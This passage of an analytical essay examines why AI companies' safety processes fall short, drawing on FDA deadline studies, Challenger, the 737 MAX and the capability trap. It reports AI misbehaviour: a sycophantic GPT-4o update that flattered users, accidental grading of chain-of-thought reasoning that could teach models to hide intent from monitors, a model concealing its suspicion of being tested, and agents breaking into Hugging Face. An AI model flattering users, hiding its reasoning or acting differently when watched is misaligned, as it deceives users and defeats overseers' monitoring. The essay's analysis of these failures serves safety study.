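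Specialists from other industries would probably help most with failures that occur where different teams' systems meet. One team may own the stop command and another the machines on which agents start programs, and both may do good work without noticing that the command doesn't reach the machines. Finding such gaps before an accident takes skill, and Robinson's account suggests that OpenAI had few people who had done this in dangerous industries. But it could have hired some for a tiny fraction of what it spends on computing. If it didn't, the most likely reason is that its leaders didn't think it needed them.

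A company could test the training explanation by hiring an experienced safety engineer to analyse one system already in use, then comparing the engineer's list of hazards with its own emails, bug reports and internal warnings. If the engineer found serious hazards that no employee had noticed, the company lacked expertise. If employees had reported the same hazards months earlier, as an engineer did before the Three Mile Island accident, more training for those employees would have changed very little.

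## Testing the process explanation

According to the process explanation, AI companies have people who can find hazards, but the companies' rules and habits keep those findings from changing anything. Testers may have too little time before a release. Their warnings may not reach the person who decides whether to release the model, or that person may hear a warning and release the model anyway because no rule requires them to consider it.

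This could explain why capability work hasn't suffered in the same way. A researcher who finds a safety problem is often asking colleagues to wait, and people tend to demand more proof before agreeing to that than before accepting something they want, such as a way to make a model more capable.

### Less time to test

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but sometimes got less than a week for newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called this "reckless".

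OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

The testers and the company could both be right. Software may now do in an hour what took a team a month in 2023, but it can only speed up tests that somebody has thought of. A person who had tested GPT-4 also told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing.

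A simple model shows what a shorter search could miss. Suppose testers take 60 days on average to find a particular hidden danger, and their chance of finding it is the same on each day they keep looking. The chance that they find it within t days is

1 − e^(−t/60).

The chance is 95% for a six-month search and 11% for a one-week search. If automation made the search ten times as fast, a week would give them a 69% chance. To match the original six months, it would have to make the search about 26 times as fast. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether its automation came close to that.

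### Drug approvals near a deadline

Nobody can compare a model that OpenAI tested for a week with an identical one that it tested for six months. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided on hundreds of medicines under deadlines. In return for fees that drug companies have paid since 1992, the agency promises to decide on 90% of new applications within ten months. The target for priority drugs is six months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

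*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The paper counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if the drug later left the market or had to carry a black box warning, the FDA's strongest. By its first count, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

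The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had missed many. His corrected figures for approvals between 1993 and 2005 were 15% of 88 drugs near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction reduced the ratio from almost five to three. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors can change them a lot. If five of the 13 were counted by mistake, the 15% would fall to 9%.

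Even if the figures are right, haste may not be the cause. Reviewers might decide easy cases early and have only difficult ones left at the deadline, and those could have had more problems however long the review took. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly addressed this problem by looking at the dates of approvals. Across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators made 18.64% of their approvals in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more adverse effects, especially those that regulators had rushed most.

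Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to finish pending cases. Reviewers may also put off hard cases until the end of a month, so the timing alone doesn't establish the cause. But the pattern extends well beyond one American agency and one disputed count of warnings, so it is fairly good evidence that people check less carefully when a deadline is close.

An AI company could look for the same pattern in its own records. It could compare the number of problems found after launch in releases whose tests finished well before the launch date with the number in releases whose tests finished on the last day. If the releases tested until the last day had more problems, setting an earlier deadline for tests might help more than hiring testers.

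### The over-flattering GPT-4o update

In the best-documented case from an AI company, some testers did have time to notice that something was wrong. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model's responses were sycophantic, meaning that they were too focused on pleasing the user. They flattered users, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

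The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of its users and fresher data. Each had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward during training for answers that got a thumbs-up from users. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then put the combined model through the usual checks.

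| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Mostly concerned malicious users, so had little to say about flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
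| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI then had to decide whether a few experts' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, mainly because users in the trial had liked it. By Sunday 27 April it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

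The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then checked it partly by asking whether users approved. A model that has learned to please people will tend to pass such a check whether or not it is good for them. The experts' unease was more independent of the training, but it was not quantified.

The warning reached the people who made the decision, so communication didn't fail. OpenAI had also discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems. But it hadn't turned that research into a launch test. OpenAI would probably have caught the problem with such a test, or with a rule that unexplained doubts must trigger a closer look, so the case is good evidence for the process explanation.

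OpenAI said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgment. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI's account does not justify letting one uneasy tester cancel any launch. OpenAI wrote it knowing how the launch had turned out, and testers may have had similar doubts about many harmless updates. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about four-fifths of the bad ones and one-fifth of the good ones. They will raise 4 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Cancelling all 23 updates would be wasteful, but spending a day finding out what bothered the testers would cause little delay. OpenAI could work out its own rate of false alarms if it recorded testers' doubts before each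 launch.

### Accidental breaches of a training rule

In some process failures, nobody notices that the company has broken its own rule, so nobody makes a decision about it. The clearest examples concern a model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. Monitors read this text for signs that a model plans to misbehave. During reinforcement learning, software called a grader scores each attempt, and the model learns to do whatever scores well. If the grader can see the reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Companies therefore try to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

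Anthropic has trained against its models' chain of thought at least three times, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Anthropic disclosed the largest incident in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), released with Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had exposed the chain of thought in about 8% of that model's training episodes, and it also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. With the older Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid training against the chain of thought.

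Redwood suggests that somebody could have caught the largest breach by reading 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of the examples contain the error, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would have to know what to look for, though, and this method wouldn't work for the smaller breach. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 would miss the error 99% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require about 30,000 examples. For such cases, Redwood proposes an automatic check in which software alters only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes.

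Redwood estimates that one person should have needed a few hours to notice the error in the earlier models and a couple of weeks to build a fairly reliable check. Anthropic could obviously spare that time, and its staff knew the rule and had the technical skill to enforce it. The most likely explanation is therefore a process failure. Redwood guesses that many teams were building training environments while nobody was responsible for checking all of them. An environment that exposes the reasoning, like a faulty monitor, also causes no visible failure.

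Redwood doesn't consider these breaches typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company wasn't relying much on the chain of thought when it assessed its models' risks. It is also unclear how much damage the breaches did. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected it was being tested but didn't write this in its reasoning. The written reasoning was therefore incomplete, but the accident may not be the cause. One Redwood researcher thinks other parts of Anthropic's training did more to make its models' reasoning less revealing.

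In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, because no breaches had been reported there. OpenAI then built a system to detect such errors automatically, searched its past training runs and found that it had made the same mistake. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the episodes.

OpenAI checked for harm and found no sign that its models' reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and its author says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry caused by the accidental grading. Some worry remains because the damage could be too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. If a model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected episodes, it might have learned to stop mentioning it with almost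 no change in its overall openness score.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Whether employees speak up depends on what they think will happen to them if they do. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They say they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning, which would make the models harder to monitor.

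According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation and wrote that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and hadn't removed it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes.

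OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. OpenAI gave no more specific reason for the firings, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

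The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs, and its security staff found that some of the three researchers it fired had used disappearing messages to talk to an outside safety researcher. The company said it had not approved the app, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and the outside researcher denies leaking any to the press.

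Without the evidence from OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell who is right. But the episode doesn't support the idea that warnings didn't reach OpenAI's leaders. Balesni had shared a link to a proposal about the new designs in a channel that included the company's chief scientist. He also said he had discussed a similar proposal of his own with a board member and a senior executive.

The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe the three did than on what the three actually did. Staff who can't tell which contacts are allowed may avoid all of them. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with the company, but OpenAI could check it with an anonymous survey. Counting the concerns employees raise would be less useful, since the number could fall because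 they were afraid or because there was less to worry about.

Secrecy may also hold back safety work more than capability work. An engineer can speed up training without talking to anyone outside the company, but arranging an independent investigation, or an agreement between rival companies to keep models' reasoning readable, requires talking to outsiders. Korbak wants clear rules for those conversations. Anthropic wrote some in October, when it gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. It told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. OpenAI said in its reply to the three researchers that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

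### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

People can come to discount a warning even when nobody is afraid to give it. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage these rings at all, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They found more damage after later flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the seals still had enough safety margin, and approved the next launch.

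On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted below-freezing temperatures for the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stop the O-rings from sealing the booster joints and argued against launching. NASA officials disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

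In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced a sequence that NASA and Thiokol repeated. They saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged that the risk had grown, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched. She had expected to find managers knowingly breaking rules to meet a schedule, but found that they mostly followed the rules and believed the shuttle was safe to fly. Much of her evidence came from documents they wrote before the accident, so hindsight couldn't have shaped what they wrote.

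She called this the normalisation of deviance. People studied the damage until it became familiar, and each safe flight seemed to confirm that they had judged it correctly. Barkett and colleagues add that the burden of proof had reversed over time, so that engineers had to prove the launch unsafe to stop it.

The shuttle's past success was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the chance of disaster had been 12% on every flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 5% of the time. The record could therefore rule out much higher failure rates, but not a rate near 12%, which almost anybody would have found unacceptable.

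NASA and Thiokol also made the mistake of comparing only the flights with damaged rings. They saw damage in both warm and cool weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage, the pattern became visible. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

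### What a study of disasters leaves out

Research on disasters can go wrong in the same way. Barkett and colleagues base their argument about AI companies on Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing's 737 MAX, all of which ended badly. Suppose 10 of 100 organisations have a disaster, and all ten had drifted away from their safety norms beforehand. If only 20 of the other 90 had drifted, an organisation that drifts has a 33% chance of disaster, and drift is an important warning sign. If 80 of the other 90 had drifted, the chance is 11%, barely above the average of 10%. Someone who studied only the ten disasters couldn't tell which of these was the case.

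Barkett and colleagues say they chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found signs of normalisation in every industry. This shows that drift is widespread, but the review collected studies of drift, so it can't show how often drift leads to disaster. If drift occurs almost everywhere, it may even be a poor predictor of disaster.

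According to the process explanation, four mechanisms now operate at once in AI companies. Companies treat safety work as friction because they are racing one another. They treat good benchmark scores and earlier launches without disaster as proof that the next launch is safe. Safety researchers and the people who approve launches work in separate groups with different incentives, and the companies write and enforce most of their own rules. Each claim is plausible, but together they only describe conditions in which drift could happen and don't show that it has.

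The cases from AI companies fit the theory unevenly. Normalisation requires people to see a breach and come to accept it, and nobody noticed Anthropic's largest chain-of-thought error. The GPT-4o launch looks more like false assurance from good numbers, but OpenAI responded by making its rules stricter, which is the opposite of drift. The shorter testing periods fit best, though only OpenAI's reasons at the time could show whether they were normalisation. Allowing less time for each model because the last one had caused no disaster would be normalisation, while allowing less because software had taken over the work would be progress.

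Barkett and colleagues propose using public documents to test whether a company is learning or drifting. Researchers could record what each revision of a company's safety framework changed and what happened shortly before it. If the company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and make its thresholds clearer or stricter, whereas if it is drifting, they should follow competitors' moves and loosen its rules. This test wouldn't require waiting for a disaster, and it could include companies that never have one. But competitors' launches and new safety findings often come within weeks of each other, so the cause of a revision may be hard to identify.

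Barkett and colleagues also recommend requiring positive evidence of safety at each step of a staged release, in which a company gives a model to a few users first and then to more. If each step happens automatically unless someone proves there is a problem, objectors face the same burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers did. The paper would also require a written reply to every safety objection. Under that rule, OpenAI would at least have had to say why its testers' doubts about GPT-4o didn't matter.

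### Experiments on near misses

Experiments can test part of the theory without relying on famous disasters, because researchers can randomly assign the outcome each participant reads about. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge a manager who had made some questionable decisions on an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but in one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third it escaped failure only by luck. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

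In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to operate an imaginary Mars rover and decide whether to keep driving when a dust storm was likely. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on. Every participant had the odds of damage, so the earlier escapes were no good reason to think that driving was safer.

This is good evidence that escaping harm by luck can make people bolder, and it answers the selection objection for that one step of Vaughan's account. It doesn't show how strong the effect is in an AI company. The participants made quick decisions about imaginary missions, and their jobs and reputations were not at stake. They also knew the odds, which AI companies usually don't. When the odds are unknown, a safe launch is some evidence of safety, and the mistake is treating it as strong evidence.

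Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later reported in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) that people became less cautious when a near miss looked like a disaster that hadn't happened, and more cautious when it looked like one that almost had. The wording of an incident report may therefore affect what its readers do next. For example, a company could write that its monitor stopped an agent before any data left the company, or that the agent had already packaged the data and the monitor caught it with four seconds to spare. If both are true, the second version is more likely to prompt readers to fix the monitor.

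## Why shortfalls persist under competitive pressure

Some shortfalls last for years even though people know about them and could fix them cheaply. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, where workers knew for eight years that the plant was burning off butane. They knew how to stop it and had most of the equipment, but they believed that they had no time for improvements and could never make a difference. When a team finally fixed the problem in the 1990s, the work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

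Production pressure might explain that delay, because people struggling to meet today's target put off other work. A lack of money, tools or training can't explain it. It's harder to explain why people don't catch up later.

### How work drifts towards danger

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the industrial risk researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) described work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers steer away from bankruptcy by demanding more output for less money, and workers steer away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to push the work towards accidents.

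Safety shortfalls can persist without anyone deciding to be unsafe. Instructions never cover every situation, so people constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save time or money. Rasmussen points out that civil servants can strike simply by following all their rules, which shows how far normal work departs from the rules.

Backup protections make the danger harder to see, because when a plant has several layers of defence, one can fail without any visible effect. Suppose each of three independent layers fails once in 100 emergencies, so that all three fail together once in a million. If two of them decay until they fail half the time, all three will fail together once in 400. The people who neglected one layer may have been counting on the other two, unaware that another department had neglected one of them.

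Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. He mapped the earlier decisions that contributed to the accident. Truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, the ferry company let too many passengers aboard, and its operations managers pressed crews for time. Each decision made sense to someone trying to save time or money in one department. Rasmussen thought that in such a system, preventing the final mistake would very likely only have delayed the accident until someone made another mistake.

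That last claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same ferry company over another ten years if the doors had been closed. Rasmussen also built his model largely from accidents, so it is little help in estimating how many companies drift and then stop in time. It is more useful for explaining why good intentions aren't enough to stop the drift. He warned that people tend to use up an extra safety margin by working faster or closer to the limit of what is safe, and that a safety campaign helps only while it continues. He preferred to make that limit visible and let people practise working near it.

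At an AI company, the boundary also moves as models gain capabilities. A team can follow last year's procedure exactly and still end up past the boundary, because this year's model can do things the procedure wasn't written to cover.

### The capability trap

Nelson Repenning and John Sterman of MIT studied why organisations don't correct such problems when they notice them. They attribute this to the capability trap, in which staff meet short-term demands by cutting the investment that maintains their own abilities. The trap consists of four feedback loops.

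| Loop | What people do | What happens to output |
|---|---|---|
| Work harder | Managers see that output is too low and press staff to put in more effort | It rises at once, but only while the extra effort lasts |
| Work smarter | Staff look for the causes of the problem and remove them | It often falls at first, then rises and stays higher |
| Shortcuts | Staff skip maintenance, training or documentation to free time for production | It rises at once and falls later |
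| Reinvestment | Staff with more ability need less time to meet targets, so they can spend more on improvement, while staff with less ability have to do the opposite | It keeps moving in the direction it is already going |

Shortfalls persist mainly because the harm from skipped work is delayed. A team that skips maintenance gains the extra hours immediately, but its machines wear out over months. Repenning and Sterman say that improving something simple, like the yield of one machine, takes a few months, while improving product development can take several years. By the time output falls, so much else has changed that nobody connects the fall to the skipped maintenance. The team then has even less time to spare, so it skips more.

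Landry and Sterman explain in *The Capability Trap* why decline is more likely than recovery. Extra production always takes time away from improvement. But when improvement saves time, managers can cut staff or raise targets instead of using the saved time for more improvement. The paper quotes a former head of Washington's Metro, who found that two-thirds of the staff would miss a safety training session because their managers needed them for "something more important".

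A safety team at an AI company could fall into the trap by spending all its time checking the next model instead of investing some in updating old tests, looking for holes in the monitor and writing down how everything works. Capability teams are under pressure too, but if they neglect their own tools, a crashed training run soon reveals the problem.

### A toy model of the trap

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A team starts with an ability of 100 and loses 5% of it each month as its tools and knowledge go out of date. If it invests a share s of its time in improvement, it gains 25 × s points of ability a month. It spends the remaining time producing, so

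next month's ability = 0.95 × ability + 25 × s

output = ability × (1 − s).

A team that invests 20% of its time gains 5 points of ability a month, exactly what it loses. Its ability stays at 100 and its output at 80. If a manager cuts the investment to zero, output jumps to 100. By month five it has dropped to 77, below the original 80, even though everybody is now working on production full time.

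| Month | Output if the team keeps investing 20% | Output if it stops | Output if it stops, then resumes in month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| 5 | 80 | 77 | 62 |
| 9 | 80 | 63 | 65 |
| 12 | 80 | 54 | 67 |
| 17 | 80 | 42 | 70 |

The manager's record still looks good after ten months, because the team that stopped investing has produced 803 units in total and the steady team 800. By then, however, the team that stopped investing has lost about 40% of its ability. If the manager moves to another job at that point, the successor will probably get the blame.

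Resuming the investment lowers output at first, from 77 to 62 in month five. For the next three months, the team produces less than it would have if it had continued without investing. A year after resuming, its output is still only 70. Someone who judged the decision after one quarter would conclude that it had failed.

Now suppose that companies release new models faster, so the team's tests go out of date twice as quickly and its ability erodes by 10% a month. Holding ability at 100 then takes 40% of the team's time and leaves output at 60. The company would need a third more staff to bring output back to 80. If the team kept investing only 20% of its time, its ability would fall towards 50 and its output towards 40. A company can therefore enter the trap by speeding up model development, even without cutting its safety team.

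The model leaves out diminishing returns. With the original 5% erosion, a team that invested half its time would eventually reach an output of 125, but few real teams could achieve that by spending half the week on improvement. Even in the model, the team's output would first drop from 80 to 50 and take ten months to recover. AI could also help a safety team update its tests faster, reducing the share of time it needs to invest.

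### Why managers blame their staff

Repenning and Sterman think managers' experience usually teaches them the wrong lesson. When output is low, a manager sees the workers but not the maintenance skipped last year, and so tends to blame the workers. Suppose a manager presses each worker for six more hours of production a week. Each finds two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that the workers had been slacking, which overestimates the effect of their extra effort threefold.

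Workers often help hide the problems that competitive pressure causes. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes engineers at a US carmaker who called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. Engineers also put off learning new design software and documenting new technology for fear of missing deadlines. As one said, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." When managers found out about the shortcuts, they trusted the engineers less and monitored them more closely, which took up even more time.

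The carmaker's managers said their engineers lacked discipline, which sounds like a problem of training or process. The engineers said they had no time to learn the new tools while doing their normal work. An investigator who interviewed only the managers would probably have accepted their explanation, recommended stricter procedures and made the problem worse.

### What the case studies found

The carmaker is the best comparison because the same executive led one programme that succeeded and another that failed. The successful one cut the time the company's factories took to make a part from about 15 days to less than one, and freed enough floor space for the company to cancel two of five planned factories. In the other, the company tried to reform how it designed new products. Engineers were supposed to document their designs so that others could reuse them, but under deadline pressure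 many didn't, and none of the engineers interviewed thought the reform had materially changed their work.

Repenning and Sterman attribute the difference to delay. Factory changes produced results within months, which relieved the pressure and freed time for further changes. Design projects took more than three years, so engineers had to put in the effort long before anyone could see a benefit. Safety work at an AI company is also slow to show benefits, and may be at a greater disadvantage than the design projects because its best result is the absence of an accident.

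In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran less of the time. Its mechanics were so busy with breakdowns that they couldn't prevent new ones. A team built a game in which staff ran a simulated plant and could see that prevention raised costs for a while before it paid off. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

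The Lima refinery used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but its managers persisted because the game had prepared them for the increase. Pumps eventually ran for an average of 58 months between failures, up from 12, and safety incidents fell by three-quarters.

These results are impressive, and they show that people can get stuck in the trap and escape it much as the theory predicts, but they don't show how often that happens. Repenning and Sterman chose the carmaker's two programmes because one was a dramatic success and the other a failure, and they acknowledge that hindsight may have biased the 64 interviews. Du Pont's plants may have differed in other ways; for example, those with better managers may have joined first. BP announced in 1996 that it would close the Lima refinery, which gave those who stayed a strong reason to save it.

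An AI company could look for the trap in its time records by checking what share of its safety staff's hours goes into improving their tools and methods, and whether that share falls before each launch. OpenAI's researchers spent much more time on safety as 2026 went on, which is evidence against the simple explanation that safety work was cut. But that increase alone doesn't rule out the trap, because in the toy model the team may need to invest much more than before.

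### Mistakes and bargains

In the capability trap, managers hurt their own output because they misunderstand what is happening, and a training game might help them. But a manager can also fully understand a shortfall and still leave it, because fixing it would cost the company more than the company would gain. This is likely when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. That manager needs a different incentive, such as a fine, a lost contract or a rule that also binds competitors.

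Researchers can study such incentives by looking at earnings targets. Stock market analysts forecast the profits of US companies, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it falls slightly short. eBay's share price dropped 22% after the company missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent per share. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) matched injury records from 2002 to 2011 with the finances of 868 US firms to test whether this pressure affects worker safety.

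According to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or only just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other firms, a difference of about five injuries per 1,000 workers. When Caskey and Ozel, who conducted the study, controlled for other differences, the injury rate at firms that met or just beat forecasts was still 5 to 15% higher. They linked the injuries to heavier workloads and to managers cutting spending that was easy to postpone.

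Financial trouble does not easily explain the pattern. Struggling firms should often miss their forecasts and prosperous firms should often beat them comfortably, but injuries were highest among the firms in between, which had the most to gain from a little extra profit. However, Caskey and Ozel could not assign earnings pressure at random, so managers who are good at just reaching a target may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

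*Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), an article for CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where injuries cost firms more in workers' compensation, where unions were strong, and among firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers under pressure thus seem to respond to what an injury would cost the firm. The two researchers suggest instead that managers lose sight of safety rather than knowingly trade it away, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

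Investors' attention can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts have lower injury rates, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety in calls with investors. Anthropic has filed to list its shares and may soon receive similar attention. Analysts could ask about safety every quarter, but the company could also face pressure to meet their profit forecasts.

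### Boeing's 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how pressure from a single competitor can compromise safety. In 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. The next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, was about to order it in large numbers, and Boeing responded by putting bigger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down, and let it act on the reading of a single sensor. False readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

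In its 2020 final report, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressure among the main causes of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. That gave Boeing a reason to play down how much the new plane differed from the old one. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf said they perceived potential undue pressure.

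Boeing also kept delivering planes with a known fault. An alert that was supposed to tell pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed didn't work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing learned this in 2017 and decided to fix it in a software update planned for 2020, but didn't inform the regulator or the airlines until after the first crash. It considered the alert unnecessary for safe flight. Indonesian investigators later found that, without the alert, the crew on an earlier flight couldn't report the disagreement. Such a report might have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor.

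Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Airbus was in the same race and its new plane had no similar crashes. Airbus had an easier job, since the A320 stood higher off the ground and had more room for large engines. But although competition made shortcuts attractive, Boeing's managers still chose which ones to take, and the company could have made MCAS compare both sensors, as it did after the crashes.

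### Pressure inside AI companies

The earliest systematic evidence from AI comes from interviews with people who worked on responsible AI, a field mostly concerned with problems such as bias and privacy. In *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners. Many described organisations that acted only after bad publicity or a complaint, and that used measures of success that didn't account for their work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 people in technology companies. These workers struggled to get attention in workplaces organised around product launches, had difficulty showing their work in the metrics that earned promotions, and lost useful contacts whenever their companies reorganised teams.

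These studies show that safety-related work was losing out to launches before the race became as intense as it is today, which makes it less likely that the race alone explains the problem. They are otherwise mainly of historical interest, because they predate the current generation of AI agents and most of the participants weren't trying to contain dangerous models. People who agree to such interviews may also be unusually frustrated.

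More recent testimony is about the race itself. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, said his team constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Jacob Coxon, who did research at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning in September, accused both companies of focusing more on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

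Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). Giving up that much money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make him right about executives' motives, which he could observe only in part.

### Anthropic's change of policy

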